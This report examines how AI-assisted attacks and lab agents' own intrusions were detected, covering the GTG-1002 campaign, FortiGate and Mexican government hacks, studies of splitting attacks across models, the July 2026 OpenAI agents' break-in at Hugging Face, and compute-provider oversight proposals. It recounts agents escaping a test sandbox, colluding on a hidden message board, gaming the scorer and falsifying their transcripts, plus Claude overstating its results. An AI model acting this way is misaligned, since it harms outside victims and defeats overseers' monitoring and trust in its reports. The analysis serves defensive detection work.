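Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude Code did most of the other work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data.

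The attackers' software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be doing authorised security tests. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after first detecting it. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long the attackers went unnoticed.

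Anthropic could see so much because the tasks and their results kept passing through Claude. Claude also kept notes on the services it had found and the credentials it had collected, so that one operator could hand over to another. A victim would have seen only its own intrusion, while Anthropic could compare activity across all the targets once it had worked out which accounts belonged together.

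Still, a log of prompts and outputs is a poor record of what happened on the targets' systems. Claude often overstated its results during the campaign and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so a count of break-ins based on its notes would have been too high. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude, so any steps the group ran on another company's model would be missing from its account of the campaign.

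The report can be criticized for not supporting its attribution or its most quoted number. Anthropic names China without giving the evidence, and publishes no internet addresses, file samples or other indicators that another security team could check. There may be good reasons to withhold some of this, but without it readers have to trust the company.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work in the GTG-1002 campaign. It infers this from the tempo and volume of requests, which peaked at thousands, with several operations per second. That rate is good evidence of automation, since no person types that fast, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy, because an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. Anthropic also doesn't explain what the percentage measures. In one of its two sample timelines, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for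 two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be about 1 to 14%, which only partly overlaps with Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort.

Even if these doubts are right, a model provider noticed an attack on many organisations from its own records. Anthropic finds misuse this way fairly often. It later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. CyberScoop reports a more recent case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. The number of attackers Anthropic missed in the same period is unknown.

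### What Amazon saw of the FortiGate campaign

FortiGate devices are firewalls that companies place between their networks and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, got into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker had limited skills, but exploited weak passwords and used commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools.

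Amazon's threat-intelligence team came across a server with attack tools on it during routine work. The attacker had also left plans, source code and victims' configurations there, unencrypted and open to anyone on the internet. Amazon writes that it did not observe any involvement of AWS infrastructure, so this was not a case of a cloud provider catching an attacker on its own machines.

So Amazon had no customer record and no telemetry from the machine. The evidence it did have was in some ways better, because it included the attacker's written plans, but Amazon got it only because the attacker was careless. A more careful group would have locked the server, and Amazon might then have seen little more than some scanning.

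The files showed that the attacker had used at least two commercial model providers, but accounts differ on what each model did. Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat the case as an example of attackers dividing up their work. Citing an analysis by the security blog Cyber and Ramen, they write that DeepSeek handled the comparatively simple reconnaissance while Claude took on the harder steps. Cyber Security News (2026), relaying the same analysis, instead reports that DeepSeek wrote attack plans from reconnaissance data the attacker had already gathered, while Claude assessed vulnerabilities. Amazon, which doesn't name the models, describes one as the main planner and toolmaker and the other as a second planner for when the attacker got stuck inside a particular network.

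From Amazon's description, the attacker seems to have used the second model for a second opinion, and there's no sign of an attempt to hide anything from either provider. In one case the attacker gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, along with working credentials, and asked how to get into more of it. A security tester hired by the victim might send a similar request, so it wouldn't prove a crime, but it would be a good reason to look at the account. Amazon doesn't say whether either model provider did so, or whether the providers were among the "relevant partners" it shared indicators with.

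Amazon published two internet addresses as indicators, but it warns that matching known indicators will be of limited use here because the attacker mostly used free tools that professional testers also use. It recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead, such as odd patterns of remote logins.

### The Mexican government intrusions

The other campaign hit Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that on 24 February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security outlined the attack and traced it to a small group that had used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine agencies. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* attributes it to one person. Live Science reports that the campaign lasted until mid-February, whereas Claims Journal's *Hacker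 Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that it began in December and lasted about a month.

The division of work between models is clearer in the attack on the Mexican government than in the FortiGate case. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* describes how the attackers sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts to produce scripts and tools, then reportedly passed the stolen data to GPT-4.1 for analysis. Claude's provider could therefore have seen the break-in, and GPT-4.1's provider could have seen the stolen data.

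Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but later complied. SC Media adds that Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command histories. A model's objections are easy for its provider to collect, and an account that keeps drawing them and rephrasing its requests deserves a closer look. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. That order of events suggests that Gambit found the activity first, although Anthropic may have noticed something earlier.

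According to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. This seems to conflict with GPT-4.1 analysing the stolen data, but the refusals may well have concerned other requests. Asking a model how to avoid detection is an obvious violation, whereas sorting a large table of names and tax numbers is ordinary office work, and OpenAI might have had no way to tell that the table was stolen. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, so the scale of the theft is also in dispute.

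### Tests of divided attacks

OpenAI had seen attackers combine models before either of these campaigns. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists "usage of multiple models" as a growing pattern. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also confirmed in October 2025 that an actor it had previously disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently flagged in a threat report. Each company had apparently seen part of that actor's work.

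The figure usually used to illustrate the problem comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which tested whether two models could together produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker open-weight model, Llama 2 70B, then added it. The pair succeeded in 43% of attempts. Neither model managed more than about 3% alone, because Claude refused to write flawed code and Llama wasn't good enough at writing the program.

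Both models are long out of date, and the 14-fold increase did not hold for every weak model. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of attempts by itself and 50% with Claude's help, so its success rate only doubled. The 300 test cases were synthetic, and GPT-4 did the grading. Jones and colleagues measured whether the attacker got the code, not whether anyone's monitoring noticed. Their result still explains why monitoring would struggle, because Claude's provider would have received a request for an ordinary, secure program, which even a perfect classifier would have let through.

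Later tests have mostly examined a related problem, in which an attacker splits the work among separate conversations with one service. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine fairly recent models on two harmful tasks, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and method, for a total of 1,080. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole job came in one request, 26% when it came step by step in one conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh agent. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase. Refusals became less common among the failed attempts as the work was spread out, so a provider would also have had fewer refusals to investigate.

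Isak and Dressman propose detecting such attacks by keeping an inventory for each user. Experts list the components that an attack needs, and the system marks each one that appears in any of the user's conversations. It raises an alarm when the user has produced a large enough share of the list. Marks never disappear, so an attacker can't hide the evidence among hundreds of innocent conversations. But an honest web developer who makes login pages and writes mailing software will also collect marks over the years. With millions of users, this could produce the same flood of false alarms that cloud detectors face.

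The method fails if the attacker splits the components between two companies. In a hypothetical example, an attack needs four components and each provider's alarm goes off at three. One provider supplies the first two and the other supplies the last two, so neither alarm goes off. Only someone with both providers' inventories could see that the attacker has all four, which is the argument for pooling signals between companies.

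An attacker with several accounts at one company creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a service can stop divided attacks if it can link the requests to one user. Without that link, all ten defences they tested either failed or blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic evidently linked accounts in the GTG-1002 case, but no company can do that for accounts it doesn't host.

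None of these later tests uses current models from competing companies to repeat the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Isak and Dressman kept each attack within one family of models and note that mixing families might work better for the attacker. Spreading an attack over several models is a problem in principle and has happened in actual attacks, but nobody has a good current estimate of how much harder it makes detection.

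### Could a compute provider fill the gap?

Attackers can avoid model providers altogether by running an open-weight model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that safeguards are much easier to remove from these models. Open-weight models are also becoming capable enough to be useful to attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite April 2026 figures from Z.ai in which its own open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored higher than Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis.

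The FortiGate campaign is a poor example of this blind spot, even though DeepSeek publishes open-weight models. Amazon describes the attacker's AI tools as commercial services, and CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* also counts DeepSeek among the commercial models. A company was therefore probably receiving the attacker's prompts through an account it could identify.

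When attackers run their own model, the owner of the machines might notice the attack instead, but no public experiment seems to have tested this. The table lists what a host could plausibly see, judging from how the FortiGate attacker and GTG-1002 worked.

| Arrangement | What a host could notice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model and attack tools on the same rented machines | Heavy use of AI chips, together with scans of thousands of outside addresses | The prompts, and whether anyone had authorised the scans |
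| Model on rented chips, tools at another host | The chip host sees busy chips and a little traffic; the other host sees the scans | Each host misses the other half |
| Model on private hardware, tools on a rented server | The scans | The model, and probably the fact that AI is involved |
| Everything on private hardware | Nothing, because there is no host | Everything |

The top row is the most promising for detection. Customers who rent machines to run a model have little reason to scan the internet from them, and Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught the ROME agent's odd traffic in much the same situation. But an attacker can avoid this kind of detection by renting a cheap server elsewhere for the scans.

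The chip host then has very little evidence to work with. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent uses five million tokens a day. At four characters per token, that is about 20 megabytes of text, or about as much data as half a minute of high-definition video. Bursts of several requests per second helped Anthropic recognise automation, but to a chip host they would look like traffic to a small company's chatbot at a busy time.

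The host of the scanning server has more evidence, because thousands of login attempts against strangers' firewalls are suspicious whether or not AI is involved. The FortiGate case is a small and discouraging test of whether hosts act on such evidence. Amazon first saw the attacker's two addresses in use on 11 January and last saw them on 18 February, 38 days later. It doesn't name the hosts or say whether they noticed, but if they did, they were slow to act. The hosts could also have found the attacker's publicly accessible files, as Amazon did, if they had checked their own addresses from the public internet. They wouldn't have needed to look inside any customer's private storage.

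Some attackers can get private hardware more easily than others. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the computing power and expertise needed for the largest open-weight models concentrate the risk among well-resourced attackers. The FortiGate attacker, who couldn't fix a failed exploit, would probably have had to keep renting hardware or using commercial services, while a state-backed group like the one Anthropic blames for GTG-1002 could buy the chips. Compute providers are therefore likely to be more useful against attackers with modest means than against the best-equipped. Detecting the best-equipped would have to start with the traffic that reaches victims, decoys and any servers the attackers still rent.

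## The Hugging Face break-in and other intrusions by laboratories' own agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while taking a test that OpenAI had set them. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that they were its own. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 by finding customers who were misusing its model, but the Hugging Face break-in involved no such customer.

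### How Hugging Face caught the agents

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped OpenAI's test environment through flaws in an internal package server, ran commands from an unsecured sandbox on another company's machines, and used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found each other on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them examine the agents' records on its premises for six days.

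The first Hugging Face machine leaked confidential settings at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026. The last action Hugging Face could recover was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, so the agents had some form of access for about 58 hours. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own timeline by the IT firm noze, lists 7,677 actions on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended around the start of Sunday, for reasons they couldn't determine. The attack was therefore already shrinking when Hugging Face cut the connection.

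Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the break-in. The company uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and a combination of several signals pointed to an intrusion. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, the system didn't raise the priority of signals from several layers of security software, so they weren't connected while the attack was under way. TryHackMe, a security training site, adds that the alert didn't trigger the on-call team, which delayed the response. In its disclosure, Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the alerting didn't work this way on the weekend of the attack.

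Hugging Face's disclosure does not include the time of the first alert, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the 58 hours passed before the alert and how much passed before a person looked at it.

### The records and who held them

Hugging Face's own telemetry was enough to show that someone had broken in, but the company needed logs from elsewhere to reconstruct the intrusion in detail. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox while it was fighting the intrusion. The company then matched those logs with records from its own data-processing machines and its API, which gave it about 17,600 actions that it grouped into some 6,280 clusters.

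The agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen credentials that investigators found after reproducing the encryption key.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't say how much time it lost before the switch.

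| Record | Who held it | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Security telemetry from production systems | Hugging Face | That an intrusion was under way |
| Agents' logs on the outside sandbox | A container rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal; Hugging Face recovered part of them | The sequence of commands |
| Monitoring alerts from the research network | OpenAI | Misbehaviour inside OpenAI, with no sign at first of a link to Hugging Face |
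| Message board and agent transcripts | OpenAI | Which agents took part, and their reasoning |
| Files in an outside storage account | A storage platform that OpenAI doesn't name | Stolen Hugging Face credentials |
| Files left in public repositories | Anyone who looked | The agents' tools and some of their results |

The last row comes from *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, in which the security firm HiddenLayer analyzed more than 500 files that the agents had left in public. Outsiders rarely get such evidence, and HiddenLayer could study it without permission from either company.

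The records also supported different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already worked out the answers they were supposed to find but expected the scorer to reject them. Hugging Face's guess was sensible and close to the truth, but a victim that can see only commands has to infer the motive behind them.

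### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the weekend of the attack. It writes that around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged port scanning in the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

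That was 14 days before the first leak at Hugging Face. On 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it went offline. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took it down, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

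Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" better describes the alert of 27 June, because the tool worked and the responders found the right cause. They apparently treated the scan as a normal part of testing hacking agents, and in most cases they would have been right. Google's agent detectors also rate port scanning as low severity by default.

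Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI says it trained the agents involved in July while agents were already using the message board, so a later run could have produced the same behaviour. A better response would have been to ask why supposedly isolated agents could talk to each other.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. This is an improvement on leaving the decision to whoever is on call, but it isn't clear how the rule would have applied on 27 June, because the responders had an explanation for the alert. If a team counts explained activity as harmless, the rule doesn't require a pause.

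The company also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This monitoring uses AI to read an agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its actions. The claim is plausible, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents openly discussed cheating and recognised that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI tuned its methods with hindsight, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim, since Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes.

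The alert that finally led to the right investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, for unusual identity-related API calls by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later, at 17:37. Before then, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring, but they probably had enough time to try.

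### How the companies realised it was the same incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown autonomous agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the disclosure with the hacking agents that had taken over its package server less than two weeks earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later technical report, which is the more direct source, gives 17 July.

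After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of a break-in on its own systems. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. The shared credentials and storage account strongly suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident, and the hostname linked it to OpenAI.

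OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had reported the unknown attacker to law enforcement.

The discovery owed a good deal to luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says was not part of the route to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company would have had no new reason to investigate. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the hostname to OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether it clearly identified OpenAI.

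Hugging Face published no hostnames, account names or other indicators in its disclosure. If Hugging Face had found the package server's hostname by 16 July and published it, OpenAI could have searched its systems and found the match that day, four days earlier than it did. OpenAI might also have removed a signing key that earlier agents had left where others could read it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found that key and used it to regain administrator access. This is conjecture, but it is the clearest example in the case of harm that may have resulted from the delay in linking victim and source.

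### Can investigators trust the agents' logs?

OpenAI writes that the agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. One of these transcripts shows the wrong word as the output of a harmless test command.

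Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors used a different log from the one it gave the outside investigators, but neither report says so. Wijk and colleagues' finding deserves more weight because they give specific examples. All the falsified entries they noticed were small tests, and setting them up left visible traces. They acknowledge that they might have missed a more careful forgery. They relied on AI classifiers to search the transcripts, which missed at least one case they already knew about.

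The investigators' independence also had limits. OpenAI supplied all the transcripts and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future. They stand by their findings, and their reading of the transcripts supports Hugging Face's statement that its exposure ended on 13 July.

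Falsified transcripts strengthen the case for records that an agent can't access. Hugging Face had some of these and, according to noze, used logs of network traffic to rule out a bulk copy of one of its internal databases. Transcripts from the agents could not have established this as reliably.

### What the hosts in between could have noticed

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a warning from any cloud or compute provider. Several hosts had relevant records, and one may have noticed something and said nothing, but there is no public evidence of that.

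Modal had perhaps the best opportunity to detect the agents. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced in Willison (2026), its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a Modal customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes without logging in, and that the agents used it. Bubna said that Modal's own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI agrees. OpenAI dates the first use of the sandbox to 08:30 UTC on 9 July, 44 hours before the first leak at Hugging Face.

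The sandbox hosted CyberGym, another benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, so attack code running there was normal. A detector that looked for attack tools would have flagged the customer's work every day, and somebody would soon have turned it off. The traffic leaving the sandbox was probably a better clue. It included short-lived tunnels, requests to outside services with other people's credentials, and uploads to public text-sharing sites. On 12 July the agents also enrolled the sandbox in Hugging Face's corporate VPN, the private network that its staff use. A benchmark has no obvious reason to join that network, but Modal would have had to know what the customer was using the sandbox for to recognize this as suspicious.

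Modal could more easily have found the open endpoint. A host can check from the public internet whether its customers' services let strangers run code, much as the hosts in the FortiGate case could have found the attacker's exposed files. Some customers will have left endpoints open on purpose, so the host would need to ask them before closing any.

Its records might also resolve a discrepancy between Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands as the sandbox's administrator from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI says the first confirmed access of that kind came at 11:34, seven and a half hours later. The companies may have counted different events, or one of them may be missing some records.

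The storage platform had fewer signs of misuse to detect. The agents logged in to a real user's account with a password or key that was already public, and uploaded files, which is normal use of such an account. Logins from unfamiliar addresses might have stood out, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the platform checks for them.

The agents controlled Hugging Face's compromised machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A script on each machine checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. Security software often looks for regular contact of this kind, but usually with suspicious servers. Because these machines existed to process datasets, requests to a Hugging Face dataset would have looked like normal activity. The agents' other channels were also ordinary public services, and noze points out that a filter based on a website's reputation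 would have let them through.

Exposed credentials were a simpler warning sign. On 10 July, about 19 hours before the first leak, the agents found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset on the site. If Hugging Face had scanned its public datasets for its own tokens, it could have cancelled these before the agents found them. The agents might still have found others, since agents in a separate OpenAI run had picked up six in May and used them to build a small relay on Hugging Face's app-hosting service. OpenAI discloses the relay in its report but does not say whether Hugging Face noticed it at the time.

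OpenAI says its own monitoring tool raised the alert of 19 July, but its cloud provider may have contributed in a small way. The alert was about identity-related API calls, which cloud audit logs typically record, so the provider probably supplied some of the records and left OpenAI to interpret them.

### Other intrusions by the laboratories' agents

Mitiga's co-founder writes in TechRadar that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. His tally, which also includes cases from other documents, comes to more than 80.

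The best-known of these cases include an OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, the government agency for health and welfare payments. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May. Claude models also broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April. In one break-in, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The false tip to the Philadelphia police also came from an Anthropic model.

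TechRadar gives the delays for several of these incidents but mostly doesn't say who discovered them.

| Act | Discovery | Who discovered it | Notice to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI finds its link on 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion; the two companies together found the source | Victim already knew; learned the likely source on 20 July |
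| OpenAI agent breaches the Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Not stated | Not stated | 10 September, 84 days after the breach |
| Gemini breaches three companies, May | Google confirms it about four months later; discovery date not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude models breach three organisations in tests dating back to April | By 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it | Not stated | Not stated |
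| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | 72 days later, about 28 September | Not stated | Not stated |

These delays measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank the companies by them. The 72 days in Philadelphia run from the act to its discovery, the 84 days in Australia run from the breach to the notice, and Google's four months end when it confirmed the Gemini breaches. Google could have discovered those breaches in June and spent the summer investigating, or found them a week before confirming them.

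Also, the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. If an agent broke into a system in May and nobody has noticed yet, the delay in detecting it is longer than any of those listed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach when it published its report on Hugging Face in August, more than two months after the breach and about two weeks before it told the Australian government. The report lists other outside services that the agents entered during the Hugging Face attack, but doesn't mention Medicare. OpenAI may not have found the breach yet, or may have considered it a separate matter. If it already knew, part of the 84 days was a delay in telling the government, which better detection would not have prevented.

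### How much time an earlier alert would have saved

OpenAI received alerts 14 days and six days before the Hugging Face break-in, investigated both, and still let the evaluations resume. It might have responded the same way to a warning from a cloud provider, though such a warning would at least have shown that the agents were reaching other companies' machines, which the June alert didn't. If Modal had spotted the misuse of its customer's sandbox on the morning of 9 July and someone had acted at once, the warning could have come up to 44 hours before the first leak. There is no evidence that Modal could have recognised the misuse or identified OpenAI as the company to contact.

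A warning after the attack would have been easier to deliver. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held records that the other needed, and they matched them on 20 July, the day OpenAI found the stolen credentials. A private way to exchange indicators could have shortened the seven days it took to identify OpenAI's agents after the cut-off on 13 July. How much time it would have saved depends on when Hugging Face first saw the hostname.

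Of these incidents, Anthropic's three break-ins are the ones a simple alert from the host would most likely have caught. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and problems with the harness. According to TechRadar, the company had misunderstood its arrangement with an evaluation partner, so test machines were connected to the live internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. If the host had known that the machines were supposed to be offline, it could have raised an alarm at their first outside connection. Almost no legitimate activity would trigger such a rule, so it would produce few false alerts. It might have cut the delay in detection from up to three months to minutes. But somebody would have had to tell the host that the machines were meant to be offline. The partner may well have believed that internet access was intended, in which case it would have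 set the rule to allow it.

The malicious package offered another chance of detection because it was on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The registry's operator could see the upload and the downloads. One of the 15 affected systems belonged to a security company, which might have been examining suspicious packages as part of its work. TechRadar doesn't say whether the operator or the company raised an alarm.

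In the Gemini case, it's hard to estimate how much time, if any, an infrastructure alert would have saved without knowing when Google discovered the breaches or which systems the agents ran on. Google usually runs its own models on its own machines. If it did here, the compute provider and the developer were parts of the same company, as they were when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the traffic from ROME. An alert might then have passed quickly from one Google team to another, but the three victims would still have had to wait for Google to tell them.

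Services Australia was better placed than any cloud provider to notice the Medicare breach, since its portal received the agent's requests. The provider hosting the agent would probably have seen an encrypted connection to a government website, which thousands of Australians also make every day. An alert about that connection seems unlikely. An early alert from anyone would have been useful for preserving evidence, though. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, and OpenAI's notice on day 84 left the Australian government six days to save the oldest relevant records. With a 90-day limit, logs of Gemini's breaches in May would have been gone before Google confirmed them. (The draft SAFE scheme for reporting agent incidents would have members preserve such evidence, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.)

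A compute provider could have done least about the false tip in Philadelphia. To the machine's host, sending a tip through a website looks much like reading a page on it. If the agent wasn't supposed to use the open web, a list of permitted destinations might have caught the connection, as in the other Anthropic cases. Otherwise, only the model's own logs, which Anthropic already had, would show that the tip was invented. The police could have questioned the tip if they had known it came from an AI model, but TechRadar doesn't say whether the message indicated this.

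## Proposals that compute providers check customers and report to governments

No host is publicly known to have warned OpenAI or Hugging Face during the July attack. For years, researchers and US officials have wanted compute providers to check who their customers are, keep records for investigators and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Most of their proposals target other dangers, mainly foreign hackers and the unreported training of very large models, so only parts of them apply to AI agents.

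Heim and colleagues argued in detail in 2024 that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks check their customers under anti-money-laundering rules. Governments otherwise depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves. A compute provider can check those reports because it already measures how much computing each customer uses. It can also refuse to serve customers who break the rules.

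### Four roles for a compute provider

The proposal has four parts, and each needs different data.

| Role | What the provider would do | Data it needs | Feasibility, in Heim and colleagues' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Protect models and customer data from theft | Records of access to its own buildings, machines and networks | Good enough against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
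| Keeping records | Keep selected records of who used how much computing | Names, payment details, login addresses, hours of chip use | High, since providers already do most of this |
| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared | Identity documents, power use, network traffic, chip activity | Likely for identity and for very large jobs |
| Enforcing | Slow, limit or end a customer's access | A violation the provider has found, or an order from the authorities | High for an account, but not currently possible for a particular model |

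Record keeping is mostly passive, since the provider stores what it already collects and hands it over when the law requires, for example in response to a warrant. Verification means actively looking for violations through spot checks or continuous monitoring of riskier work. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty and suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

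The last row is important for agents. A provider can suspend an account within minutes if the authorities name it. But if an agent had copied itself to several accounts, the authorities would need to order the provider to stop every copy of the model, and the provider would have to look through its customers' code or data to find the copies.

### What a provider can learn without reading the content

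Heim and colleagues rank the available data by how much it reveals about the customer's work, starting with identity and billing data. Customers can fake some of their identity details but can't easily fake billing data, because the provider counts the chips and the hours. The next level is the power a cluster draws and the traffic between its machines, followed by the activity of individual chips and their memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that such companies often collect this technical data already, to tune their services. The most revealing level is the customer's code and data, which providers normally can't inspect and which Heim and colleagues think they shouldn't.

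From the outer levels a provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used. The simplest method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the time and the share of that speed they are likely to reach. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For 40,000 of them running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 34% of top speed, the sum is

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 10²⁶ operations

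A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs of that size or larger. (Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run needs somewhat more chips, around 60,000.) The result is only an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have run several.

The provider can also try to work out what kind of job a customer is running, which researchers call workload classification. A very large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. A model answering users' requests tends to have a less even load and constant outside traffic.

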